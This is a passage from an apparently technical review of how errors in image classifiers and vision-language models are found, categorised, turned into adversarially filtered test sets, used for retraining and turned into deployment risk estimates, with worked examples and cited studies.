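Four votes out of 14 is a low threshold. If every rater picked one of the eight options at random, any given reason would still reach it on about 9% of pairs. The three main reasons reach it well above that rate, so careless clicking cannot account for them. But raters agreed poorly even on whether the machine was right, and a reason can count for a pair when ten of its 14 raters did not choose it.

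### From reasons to causes

The raters could see whether a picture was a painting or out of focus, but they had no information about how the model had reached its answer, so they could only guess whether it "relied too much on the background". In the published example of a missed bird, 86% of the raters blamed the background. They may be right, but a bird against a confusing background may also be small, dark or half hidden, which could also explain the error.

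*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts the errors of compressed models by assigning each failure to the cause that, "if corrected alone, would make the prediction correct". This definition suggests testing a photograph by changing only its background and running the model again. The scores below are invented.

| Version of the photograph | Score for "bird" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 |
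| Bird cut out and pasted back in the same place | 0.05 |
| Bird pasted onto open sky | 0.90 |
| Open sky without the bird | 0.10 |

The second version checks that the editing itself doesn't affect the answer, and the fourth checks that the model doesn't label empty sky "bird". These results would make the background a convincing explanation. If the score had stayed near 0.05 on the open sky, the raters' explanation would have failed.

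One photograph is not enough to validate a category. An organiser would need to repeat the experiment on a random sample of missed birds where raters blamed the background, and on a second sample where they blamed something else. If the open sky helped equally in both samples, the raters' reasons would not help identify the cause.

Visual similarity is harder to test, because almost any wrong label looks like an understandable confusion once you know the model's answer. People who have not seen the answers could rate how much each of several hundred pictures resembles a muffin. If the model makes errors more often on the pictures with high ratings, then similarity predicts its errors.

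An easier experiment is to cover part of the picture. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) placed a soft-edged black patch over about a third of an image, in three positions, and asked people and models to describe what was left. If covering a region changes a model's description a lot, the model depends on that region. The method needs only a model's answers, so it works even when the model's inner workings are secret. However, a large black patch is unusual in a picture, and a model may react to the patch itself as well as to the loss of what is behind it.

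### Why the correct answers matter

A feature can be common among errors simply because it is common in photographs. The CATS4ML data cannot rule this out, because raters gave reasons only when they thought the machine was wrong. If people would also find the background misleading in 30% of the correctly labelled photographs, the 30% among the 710 hardest pairs would not help explain the errors.

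Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, avoided this problem by describing every image in a test set, whether or not models got it right. Trained annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical images of its class. They ticked which of 16 factors set it apart, such as pose, lighting, texture or an object in the way. For each factor, the researchers then calculated

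error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / error rate on all images.

A factor's error ratio is its share of the errors divided by its share of all images, so a ratio of 1 means the factor is as common among the errors as it is overall. One vision transformer misclassified 16% of all images. Its ratios for texture, occlusion (something blocking the object) and subcategory (an unusual type within the class) were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it misclassified about a third of the images with each of these factors.

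Annotators ticked pose for 80% of the images and background for 71%, so someone who looked only at the errors would have found unusual poses and backgrounds in most of them. Yet when Youbi Idrissi and colleagues grouped images by their single most important difference, models did comparatively well on the pose and background groups. This undermines the CATS4ML paper's description of background as a primary cause of failure, which rests on errors alone. It doesn't refute the CATS4ML raters, since a background can be unusual without being misleading.

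The same analysis found similar types of error across 2,200 models of many designs, so failure modes found on one family of networks may well apply to others. This makes the narrow choice of models in CATS4ML somewhat less of a concern. The evidence is thinner than the number of models suggests, because they were all tested on the same 50,000 images, and an object in the way was the main difference in only 80 of them. Only one annotator described each image. The official labels were also less accurate for the factors that gave models trouble, so some of the apparent failures may be errors in the labels.

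Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also trained the same network many times, varying only the random seed and the strength of one kind of image alteration. Stronger random colour changes made the network more robust to unusual colours and brightness, as expected, but also more sensitive to pose. Correcting one failure mode can therefore worsen another that seems unrelated.

### Reviewing every mistake

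CATS4ML raters worked quickly and in large numbers. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) instead had a panel of five researchers slowly examine all 676 apparent mistakes that one strong model, a vision transformer with three billion parameters, made on 20,000 ImageNet images.

For each apparent error, the panel decided whether the model was wrong, whether the official label was right, and what kind of mistake it was. In 221 cases, no earlier reviewer had judged the model's answer, so all five panellists voted separately and then discussed any disagreement. Sometimes a single panellist noticed evidence that changed the outcome. For instance, the model had labelled a car a taxi, though only the yellow paint suggested it was one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up the city's taxis and found the same type of car and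 licence plate, which showed that the model was right.

Of the 676 apparent mistakes, 298 (44%) were correct answers, unclear cases or problems with the official label. The panel assigned each of the other 378 to one of four categories.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion between similar classes | 64.0% | A wall clock labelled "sundial" |
| Confusion with a class outside the label list | 14.3% | A chinchilla, which has no ImageNet class, labelled "hamster" |
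| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | A desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer, labelled "desktop computer" |
| Unusual example of its class | 7.9% | A stove labelled "hamper" |

The first two categories correspond roughly to visual similarity in CATS4ML and make up 78.3% of the mistakes, compared with 23% of the rated CATS4ML pairs. The difference probably comes more from the tests than from the models. On ImageNet, a model must choose among 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, so a wrong answer is usually similar to the right one. The CATS4ML models had to give a yes-or-no answer for each of 23 mostly unrelated labels, so a model could miss a bird without confusing it with anything else. Shares of failure modes from different tests are therefore not comparable, even when the categories have similar names.

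Some checks support the panel's categories. The panel judged 80.9% of mistakes between classes with the same parent in a standard word hierarchy to be confusions between similar things, compared with 54.3% for classes three levels apart. The share of mistakes in each category also did not differ significantly for a second, more accurate model or for another set of images, although that set contributed only 53 mistakes.

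The panel also rated severity and judged 40.7% of the mistakes to be major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. CATS4ML lacks these ratings, which are useful because a developer might reasonably ignore a confusion between two white sheepdogs but not a tray of dough labelled "jigsaw puzzle".

To understand the spurious correlations, Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the ten training images most similar to a misclassified one, according to the model's own features. For a picture wrongly labelled "dishwasher", eight of the ten showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. For a hammer standing upright outdoors, which the model had labelled "shovel", all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors. These results suggest that the model associates cluttered dishes with dishwashers, and objects standing upright outdoors with shovels. A developer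 could test the second explanation by photographing the same hammer on a workbench.

### What a model should know and what it uses

In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) have people name the objects behind a model's confident error. In their main example, a model labelled a kitchen "conference room". People's answers showed that the model had relied on a chair and the ceiling when it should have used the microwave, oven, counter and sink.

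The method has two tasks for people:

- In the "should know" task, workers see the image with a list of objects and relations that a program has detected. They correct the list, rate how relevant each item is to recognising the room, and choose the smallest set that would be enough.
- In the "really knows" task, workers see a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to the model's answer. They draw boxes around the highlighted objects, name them and rate their relevance.

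Comparing the two sets of answers produces short descriptions of the error, such as "kitchen, missed the oven, labelled conference room" or "conference room, misled by the sofa, labelled living room". The method then applies each description to similar images that the model also labelled with high confidence. These descriptions are easier to test than "misleading background" because they specify which object to remove from the picture.

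Sharifi Noorian and colleagues checked the descriptions by creating errors whose cause they knew. For example, they removed pictures with beds from the training data for every type of room except bedrooms, so that the model would learn to treat a bed as proof of a bedroom. They also removed kitchens with ovens, so the model would not learn that ovens belong there. They then measured what share of the images the method attributed to a planted cause had that cause (precision), and what share of the images with that cause the method found (recall).

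| Planted cause | Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed misleads the model into "bedroom" | 618 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Person misleads the model into "kindergarten" | 488 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Model ignores the oven in a kitchen | 45 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Model ignores a woman at a table in a conference room | 16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| All misleading objects | 1,115 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| All ignored objects | 428 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

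These results are for one network on one dataset. The method was much more precise about objects the model had wrongly relied on than about objects it had failed to use. That makes sense, because a saliency map can show that a model relied on a bed, but not that it would have given the right answer if it had used the oven. The "should know" task uses human opinion to fill this gap, but adding it to the "really knows" task improved precision and recall by only about 5%.

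Planting known causes of error in a model is the best check in any of these studies, but it needs stronger evidence that the planting worked. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues relied on the fact that their models overfitted, meaning that they did better on the training images than on new ones. Overfitting has many causes, so it does not show that a model learned the planted one. Testing the model on the same dormitory with and without a bed would have been more direct.

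### Errors of vision-language models

The CATS4ML models are old, and many people now use vision-language models instead, which answer questions about images in text. Recent error analyses of these newer models use different images and tasks, so they can show whether similar failures still occur, but not how much rarer they have become.

As with the older models, some apparent failures are faults in the labels. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 ImageNet images and allowed several correct labels for each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 76.4% to 82.4% accuracy, and a weaker model gained 10.8 percentage points.

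Even the new labels had mistakes. Among images whose new labels left out the original one, the researchers had people review those where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels. In about half of these cases, the reviewers replaced the new label with GPT-4o's answer or added that answer to it. They saw the answer among several anonymous suggestions, which may have influenced them. Still, anyone who sorted these cases into failure modes without such a review would have classified many correct answers as errors.

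Confusing classes that look alike remains a failure mode. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) examines classification among closely related classes, where a model might mistake a song sparrow for a fox sparrow. Of the wrong answers on new images, 94.2% confused a pair of classes that had also been confused in an earlier collection of errors. The 100 most common confusions accounted for 45.5% of the new mistakes. Vasudevan and colleagues had found no such pattern, and most of the confusions they recorded occurred only once or twice. But they had only 378 mistakes across 1,000 classes, so confusions had little chance to recur.

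Classifiers also still misclassify objects that look unusual. Kisel and colleagues give the example of an espresso served in a goblet. They also show a small, distant suspension bridge that one model identified as the Brooklyn Bridge. They give one picture for each type of difficulty and no counts, so the examples don't show how common these failures are.

The evidence on misleading surroundings is weaker. *Edge Reliability Gap* includes a category called prior bias, for answers that fit what is expected in such a scene but not what the picture shows. This is close to the CATS4ML background category, but the paper tests compressed models built for small devices, and larger models may do better.

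Murlidaran and Eckstein compared nine models from 2017 onwards, including stronger ones such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 from 2025, on 200 images, half of them film scenes with complicated social situations. The older models often overlooked objects, misidentified them or described things that were not there. These errors had almost disappeared in the newer models, but those models still tended to rely on different parts of the picture than people do, which the researchers measured with black patches.

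This remaining error is uncertain, because the researchers identified it for each image from a correlation over just three patch positions. The error also had the smallest effect on the quality of the descriptions. 200 images are far too few to rule out rare failures, and they weren't picked for fooling models, as the CATS4ML participants' images were.

Models that answer in their own words can fail in a way that the CATS4ML list doesn't include. According to *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026), their answers are mostly correct but tend to be too general, such as "bird" for a song sparrow. CATS4ML would count that as a success, because "bird" was the label in question. When the researchers let a model answer 64 times and kept the best answer, it was often much more specific, so the model had the knowledge but usually didn't use it.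 Even then, some answers were too general, particularly when the task was to distinguish very similar car or aircraft models.

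## Testing and retraining models on the found images

Researchers can use the found images to test other models or to retrain the model that misclassified them. The results are easy to misread because the collection includes only images that some model got wrong.

### A test made of one model's errors

Suppose models A and B each label 90% of 10,000 ordinary photographs correctly. A researcher keeps the 1,000 photographs that A got wrong and uses them as a new test set, so A scores zero on it. If B's errors are independent of A's, B still scores 90%. If B shares half of A's errors, it scores 50%. The table also includes model C, an improved version of A that makes half of A's errors and no new ones.

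| Model | Accuracy on all 10,000 photographs | Score on A's errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% |
| B, errors independent of A's | 90% | 90% |
| B, half its errors shared with A | 90% | 50% |
| C | 95% | 50% |

C makes half as many errors as B on ordinary photographs, but if B's errors are independent of A's, B scores 40 points higher than C on the new test. The score depends heavily on how much a model's errors overlap with A's, which has little to do with how good the model is.

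Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, make this objection to language benchmarks. They argue that such tests reward developers for models that are "different without being better". A developer could, for instance, avoid all of A's training data so that the new model makes different mistakes. They also point out that selecting A's errors can remove from the test whole skills that A has mastered, so a new model could lack one of those skills without losing any points.

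Pooling the errors of both models helps only a little. If their errors are independent, at least one of A and B fails on 1,900 photographs, and each scores 47% on them. This treats A and B equally, but a third model with the same accuracy and independent errors would score 90%. It is better to also test every model on photographs that A got right, and to weight the scores on the two groups by how common each group is. For C, this gives 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 100% = 95%, which is its true accuracy.

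*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) describes a similar check. The researchers had chosen half of their rotated objects because a network called EfficientNet failed on them, so they also compared people and models on the other half, which EfficientNet had recognised. If anything, that half favoured networks, but people were still nearly 100% accurate on it, while the best network that worked from images alone reached 82%.

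### Changing the selecting model

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much it matters which model is used to select the test questions. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter the test questions in four language datasets. The filter trains many simple classifiers on the selecting model's internal features, removes the questions that most of them answer correctly, and repeats.

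Filtering with a stronger model generally left harder questions. On one dataset, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After the strongest model had filtered the questions, no model scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. Almost every model fell several places when it had filtered the questions itself, and none rose.

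Some of the changes in ranking are unsurprising, because if all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few questions can move one of them several places. But chance cannot explain why the model used for selection consistently fell.

The filter also tended to keep questions on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each question, and they agreed less about the remaining questions when the selecting model was stronger. An organiser who collects a model's errors without checking the labels will therefore collect disputed cases too. CATS4ML dealt with this by using many raters and setting ambiguous pairs aside. It also scored submissions against an average of several models, which Phang and colleagues suggest as a way to reduce the penalty on any single model.

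Phang and colleagues found similar signs in questions that people had written to fool a model, though they had too few such datasets for firm conclusions. In two rounds of one collection, the model that the writers were trying to fool scored clearly below chance. Phang and colleagues recommend evaluating a wide range of models, and not judging how hard a test is by the score of the model used to select its questions.

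Bowman and Dahl themselves give a reason to use hard tests. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as many test items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. If models already label most photographs correctly, most of the labelling budget for a random test set goes to photographs that no longer show which model is better. They would keep conventional benchmarks for regular use and add occasional contests that compare how hard it is to find errors in different systems.

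### Three ways to choose difficult images

ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and Natural Adversarial Objects are all collections of difficult photographs, but a model's errors played a different part in each.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A, a test set described in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), from photographs of 200 ImageNet classes. They downloaded the photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where users had already named the subject. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph and deleted it if either version labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, at most 15 times on the shortlist. Graduate students then picked clear photographs with a single subject. For dragonflies, the ResNet-50 filter reduced 81,413 photographs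 to 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions reduced those to 1,452, and the students selected 80. The whole set has 7,500 images.

The 15% limit applies to the correct class, so a network could have spread its confidence thinly over many wrong classes and the photograph would still qualify. Some of the images may therefore be known unknowns. (*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) gives a different account, in which the filter deleted errors made with low confidence.)

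According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples*, ObjectNet's creators paid people to photograph objects while controlling the background, rotation and viewpoint. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) gives the dataset's size as 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. No model was used to select the images, so a low score cannot come from a filter that targeted one network's weaknesses. But the photographs follow the creators' idea of what makes objects hard to recognise, and do not represent what people ordinarily photograph.

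*Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents a test set for detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name it. Lau and colleagues ran a detector called EfficientDet-D7 on the training images of Open Images, the source of the CATS4ML photographs. They kept 43,860 images in which it had named something wrongly with confidence above 0.8. Five people then checked each image and rejected drawings and objects that were blurry, partly hidden or badly boxed, which left 7,934 images. The confidence rule makes this test set the closest of the three to a collection of unknown unknowns, but it covers only false positives and wrong names. Lau and colleagues left out missed objects, which they considered too common in crowded scenes.

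They scored detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects and draws fewer false boxes. The detectors were trained to recognize only the 80 types of object in COCO, so the last column excludes detections of anything else, such as a moth that a detector labels an umbrella.

| Detector | COCO | Natural Adversarial Objects | Same, COCO's types of object only |
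|---|---|---|---|
| Faster RCNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

EfficientDet-D7 scored 74.5% lower on the new images than on COCO, while the older Faster RCNN scored only 36.3% lower. Lau and colleagues conclude that the latest detectors are no more robust on these images. But the images were selected because EfficientDet-D7 failed on them, which undermines that conclusion. Within the EfficientDet family, scores improve from D2 to D4 on both tests, but D7 scores lower than D4 on the new images despite scoring higher on COCO. Selection bias would produce this pattern. All the detectors had low scores, so the images are clearly difficult, but the table is poor evidence about which detector is most robust.

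### From 2% to 93% on ImageNet-A

Most classifiers scored 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. If their errors had been independent of ResNet-50's, they should have done roughly as well on ImageNet-A, but DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored about 2%. Part of that drop may come from photographs that are harder for everyone, although Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would get about 90% right. The result does show that the networks of the time made many of the same errors, which weakens the objection that the collection only exposed errors peculiar to ResNet-50.

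The table compares the early scores with those in Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-ViE*, a paper from Meta.

| Network | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% | |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% | |
| ResNet-50, trained first on 14 million images | 11.4% | |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% | |
| EVA 18B | 87.3% | 82.2% |
| PE-core G | 92.6% | 88.2% |
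| MoE-ViE-H | 93.2% | 87.0% |

*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) notes that in the original tests, leading models performed about 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. It argues that the testers should have cropped each picture to the object, because they were running models made for single objects on cluttered scenes. Some of the original drop may therefore come from how the test was run.

Like CLIP, the last three networks learned from captioned images, and they label a photograph by finding the closest class description. They were not trained specifically on ImageNet's labels, so they may make different errors from ResNet-50, which would help on ImageNet-A. This cannot explain all of the improvement, because the same networks score 82–88% on ObjectNet, whose images no network filtered.

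Zhang and colleagues' comparisons give some idea of the causes. Two networks that trained on the same number of captioned images from the same collection scored 27.8% and 72.4% on ImageNet-A. The better one had about three times as many parameters and divided the image into smaller patches, so it could use finer detail. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, its advantage was only 12 points. Adding many sub-networks to the smaller network, with only a few active at a time, raised its ImageNet-A score from 27.8% to 40.4% while keeping the computation per image roughly the same. A larger network with such sub-networks scored 75.4% after the basic training, and about 89% in a version with more data, higher resolution and further training on video. These changes were made together, so the figures do not show how much each one contributed.

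Earlier attempts to improve ResNet-50 by changing only its training had achieved little. Hendrycks and colleagues tried several ways of altering the training images, such as pasting part of one picture into another, and the best raised the score by about five points.

MoE-ViE-H and PE-core G rank in opposite order on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and their difference on ImageNet-A amounts to about 45 images, so the test no longer gives much evidence of which is better. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) cites earlier work which found that filtered test sets can stop distinguishing between models sooner than ordinary ones. A set of ResNet-50's errors was hard in 2019 because other networks made the same errors. Once newer networks stop making them, the set contains little that was chosen to be difficult for those networks. A score of 93% shows that a model avoids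 most of these old errors, but a new search might still find many others.

### Public images in the training data

A high score can also mean that a model has seen the test images before. The photographs in ImageNet-A were on public websites, with names or tags from users, before Hendrycks and colleagues collected them. A developer who gathers billions of captioned images from the web could pick up the same photographs without downloading the test set. MoE-ViE was trained on 3.5 billion image-text pairs, of which 1.5 billion are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the whole collection for overlap. Using a bigger network with the same data raised the score substantially, which suggests that overlap explains at most part of the result, if it contributed at all.

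ObjectNet's creators used its licence to try to prevent leakage. The licence forbids tuning a model's parameters on the images and requires anyone who posts an image online to keep its one-pixel red border. The border presumably helps developers recognise the images and remove them from training data, but only if they look for it.

Keeping some images private from the start is a stronger safeguard. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they could have selected hundreds more dragonflies from the shortlist, so an organiser could publish 80 images and hold back another 80 chosen the same way. Two random halves of the same selection should be about equally hard, apart from sampling error, so if a model later scored 93% on the public images and 75% on the private ones, leakage would be a likely explanation.

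CATS4ML has an unusual leakage problem, because its photographs are in Open Images, where many of the machine-generated labels are wrong. A model trained on those labels may have learned to label a particular photograph of a bagel as a muffin, so leakage could lower its score on that photograph.

Parrish and colleagues report no CATS4ML results for current models, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested one on the collection since. The data are public, so the test would be easy to run. Parrish and colleagues also kept the pairs that fooled none of their six classifiers, which would help reveal any new errors a current model makes. But a better score would not by itself show progress, because some of the older models had produced the labels participants were trying to prove wrong.

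### What retraining can repair

Adding images a model got wrong to its training data can change the model in several ways. For example, the classifier that relied on colour did so because its training data had no white dogs. Once the developer adds correctly labelled white dogs, colour no longer predicts the label, and the model may learn to use noses and whiskers instead. That would also help it classify white dogs that aren't in the training data.

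However, a large network can fit a hundred extra photographs one by one, for example by learning the sofa in one and the lawn in another. It would then label those photographs correctly but still fail on new white dogs. Or it may overcorrect, treating white fur as a sign of a dog and mislabeling white cats. The scores below are invented.

| Result of retraining | White dogs used in training | New white dogs | New white cats | Ordinary test set |
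|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0% | 3% | 98% | 95% |
| Repair | 99% | 91% | 97% | 95% |
| Memorisation | 99% | 5% | 98% | 95% |
| Overcorrection | 99% | 93% | 55% | 94.9% |

The retrained models score the same on the photographs used for training and almost the same on the ordinary test set. Testers need new photographs of white dogs to detect memorisation and photographs of white cats to detect overcorrection. The new photographs should also come from a separate search. If one participant found twenty pictures of the same dog and these were split between training and testing, a model that had only memorised that dog would appear to be fixed.

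The developer also needs a control, because a model that has failed on every image in a set can hardly do worse. The networks used to filter ImageNet-A scored zero because the set includes only images they misclassified, and a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scored 2.17% without training on the found images. A fair control would be a second model, retrained the same way with an equal number of random photographs.

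Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the other 20%. Accuracy stayed below 2%, and the correct class was among the network's top five answers less than 5% of the time. This is surprising because the training images had been through the same filter as the test images.

One possible reason is that the errors were too varied. The 80% share comes to about 30 images per class, and because repeated confusions were limited, few images showed any one mistake. ResNet-50 may also have been too small to learn much from them, since larger networks and newer designs did better without training on any images from the set. The experiment used only one network, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

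Han and colleagues had more success when they retrained their classifier on suspicious images, and its accuracy on new photographs rose substantially. But most of its errors had occurred simply because the training data lacked three classes. Retraining probably works better when a developer has many examples of one kind of error than when the errors are a broad mixture.

Training a network further on a new kind of material is known to risk making it less accurate on ordinary material. Attenberg and colleagues trained a model only on the pages found in Beat the Machine, and it did poorly on pages from the inspectors' sample. When Zhang and colleagues trained their image network on video, it became substantially worse at labelling photographs. Mixing ordinary images back into the training recovered only part of the lost accuracy and limited the gains on video.

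They had better results with a copy of the original network as a reference. During training, they showed the same video frame to both networks and penalised the new one for giving a different output:

total loss = loss on the new task + β × (1 − cosine similarity of the two outputs)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the penalty is zero if the new network responds to the frame as the old one did. The weight β sets how strongly the penalty discourages change. The researchers also froze parts of the network that seemed to store what it had learned about images. A developer could try the same approach with found errors, but should apply the penalty only to ordinary photographs, because the old network's output on the found errors needs to change.

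### Whether repeated rounds keep helping

After retraining, an organiser can ask people to find images that the new model gets wrong, add them to the training data and train again. Researchers call this a dynamic benchmark. Shirali and colleagues studied mathematically whether the models keep improving over repeated rounds.

In the basic design, each round mixes the original data with the errors from all previous rounds, in equal shares. The design relies on the generous assumptions that developers can always train a model whose error rate on the current mix is at most ε, and that people can always collect a representative sample of the model's errors. At the end, the models from all the rounds vote on each image.

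If ε were zero, three rounds would be enough. No model would repeat an error that people had already found, so no two models would share an error. For each image, at least two of the three models would be correct.

If ε is 1% and the original data is typical of the images that matter, the first model is wrong on at most 1% of those images. Its errors make up half of the next mix, so the second model can be wrong on at most 2% of those errors. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of all images. In the third round, each part is a third of the mix, so the third model can be wrong on at most 3% of any part. The third and first models are both wrong on at most 0.03% of all images. The third and second are both wrong on at most 0.06%, because the second may be wrong on up to 2% of ordinary images. The vote fails only if at least two models are wrong, which happens on at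 most 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.11% of images. In general, three rounds reduce the error from the order of ε to the order of ε².

Further rounds bring no comparable guarantee, because each set of errors becomes a smaller part of the mix. After 99 sets of errors, the mix has 100 parts, so a model could fail on every white dog from the first round and still meet the target of 1% error on the whole mix. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the final vote is wrong on at least ε²/8 of images however many rounds there are. With ε at 1%, this is 0.00125%, far below the 0.11% in the example, so later rounds may still help in practice, but the error is not guaranteed to keep shrinking towards zero.

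They also simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, and on a set of sentence pairs. They kept only examples that an existing model had labelled correctly, so a perfect score was possible, and gave more weight to the examples each new model got wrong. In both cases, the error of the models' combined vote levelled off above zero. The simulations used small models and no human searchers, but they suggest that the worst case can occur with real data.

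Wrong or disputed labels make this problem worse. Suppose 4% of images have random yes-or-no labels, and a model also makes real mistakes on 1% of all images. It will disagree with about half of the random labels, or 2% of all images. Two-thirds of the "errors" that people find will then come from random labels, and retraining on those images teaches the model nothing useful. Shirali and colleagues prove that such images can come to make up a substantial share of the data. For CATS4ML, this is a strong reason to leave the ambiguous pairs out of any retraining that treats one answer as correct.

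A more elaborate design does better in theory. The organiser runs three rounds, treats the vote of the three models as a single model, and collects its errors. The organiser adds these errors to the mix for a second set of three rounds, then does the same for a third set. A vote among the three combined models has an error on the order of ε³. This design takes nine models and much more coordination, and people still have to find errors that become rarer each time.

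Experiments in which people find the examples that fool models come mainly from language tasks, and the results are mixed. Phang and colleagues summarise studies in which training on text written to fool a model improved performance on other text of that kind but reduced it on text from other sources. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), however, reports that training on such data gave the best results at the time on existing tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It also reports that fewer examples were needed for the same benefit, though people had to verify each one.

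*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) may help reconcile these findings, because it followed the process for 20 rounds. The researchers compared ordinary examples, examples written to fool a fixed model, and examples written to fool a model updated after every round. Ordinary examples were better at first, but their benefit soon levelled off. After many rounds, the examples written to fool a model gave significantly better results, especially when the model had been updated, so a short experiment could miss their benefit.

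The 20-round experiment shows that finding errors can be a better use of people's time than collecting more ordinary examples, at least on one language task. This doesn't contradict the theory, which concerns whether error can keep falling towards zero. Developers of image classifiers would have to test separately whether the finding holds for images, using new photographs of each failure mode and an ordinary test set in every round.

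## Estimating deployment risk from found errors

Paritosh calls unknown unknowns a large risk when people deploy a model. The size of the risk depends on how often the difficult images turn up, how often the model gets them wrong, and how much harm each error does. ISO (2022), the current international standard on hazards from driving systems that work as designed, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For an image classifier with several failure modes, this can be written as

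risk per image = Σ (prevalence × failure rate × cost)

The estimated risk is a sum over failure modes, in which each mode contributes its prevalence times its failure rate times the average harm from one error. Prevalence is the share of deployment images that belong to the mode, and the failure rate is the share of those images that the model gets wrong. Each image should belong to only one mode, or the sum will count some errors twice.

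A challenge can show that a failure mode exists and may suggest a failure rate. It can't measure how common the failure is in deployment, because participants choose which images to submit. It also can't measure the harm these errors cause, which depends on how people use the classifier's labels.

### A test set with a misleading error rate

A hypothetical phone app names the food in a photograph and warns people with allergies. Participants in a challenge have found three kinds of error. The app mislabels drawings of food, which is a nuisance. It labels soup in a mug "coffee", which makes the user's calorie count wrong. It also labels fruit-shaped marzipan "fruit", so it could fail to warn someone allergic to the almonds in marzipan.

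| Kind of image | Prevalence | Failure rate | Cost of an error | Errors per million images | Cost per million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings of food | 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 1 | 600 | 600 |
| Soup in a mug | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| Marzipan fruit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | 10,000 | 0.95 | 9,500 |

These modes cause errors on about 610 images in a million. Marzipan accounts for about one in 640 of these errors but 93% of the total cost.

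Now suppose that 70% of the images in the challenge's test set are drawings, 25% show soup and 5% show marzipan. The app's error rate on this set is 0.70 × 60% + 0.25 × 90% + 0.05 × 95%, or about 69%. That is more than 1,000 times the rate in deployment, and it would have been higher if participants had sent in more images of soup.

The test set is also a poor guide to which errors to fix. Correcting every error on drawings would cut the set's error rate from 69% to 27% but reduce the risk by only 6%, while correcting every error on marzipan would cut the error rate only to 64.5% but reduce the risk by 93%.

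Failure rates calculated from challenge submissions may be too high because participants choose images they expect the classifier to get wrong. For example, a participant might look at 200 pictures of marzipan and submit only the 20 that seem most likely to fool it. Any sample that favours difficult cases has the same problem, including the stratified sample that Attenberg and colleagues compared with Beat the Machine.

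### Measuring a failure mode in two stages

A developer can use the challenge to find and describe a failure mode, then measure it on a random sample of deployment images. A person must be able to tell from the description whether an image belongs to the mode without knowing the model's answer. "Marzipan in the shape of fruit" meets this requirement, but "marzipan that looks like fruit to the app" doesn't, because it would make the failure rate 100% by definition.

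In the random sample, the share of images that fit the description estimates the prevalence, and the share of those images that the model mislabels estimates the failure rate. A sample of 100,000 images from the food app would contain about 100 drawings, about 60 of them mislabelled. The standard error would be about 10% of the estimate for the prevalence and about five percentage points for the failure rate. One person could check the sample in about 156 hours at 5.6 seconds per image, which was the average time per pair in the first CATS4ML rating task.

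That sample would probably contain no marzipan. Finding about 100 pictures of it by random sampling would mean checking 100 million images, which would take some 156,000 hours, or 86 working years. The developer can instead measure the failure rate by buying marzipan and photographing it in many kitchens. These pictures may differ from the ones users take, but this method avoids most of the checking. The developer still has to estimate the prevalence of marzipan from deployment images or related data, such as sales figures.

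Prevalence also depends on how the model is used. Drawings of birds may be common in a children's app and absent from wildlife camera images, so the same failure mode can pose very different risks for two developers using the same classifier.

### What a clean random sample proves

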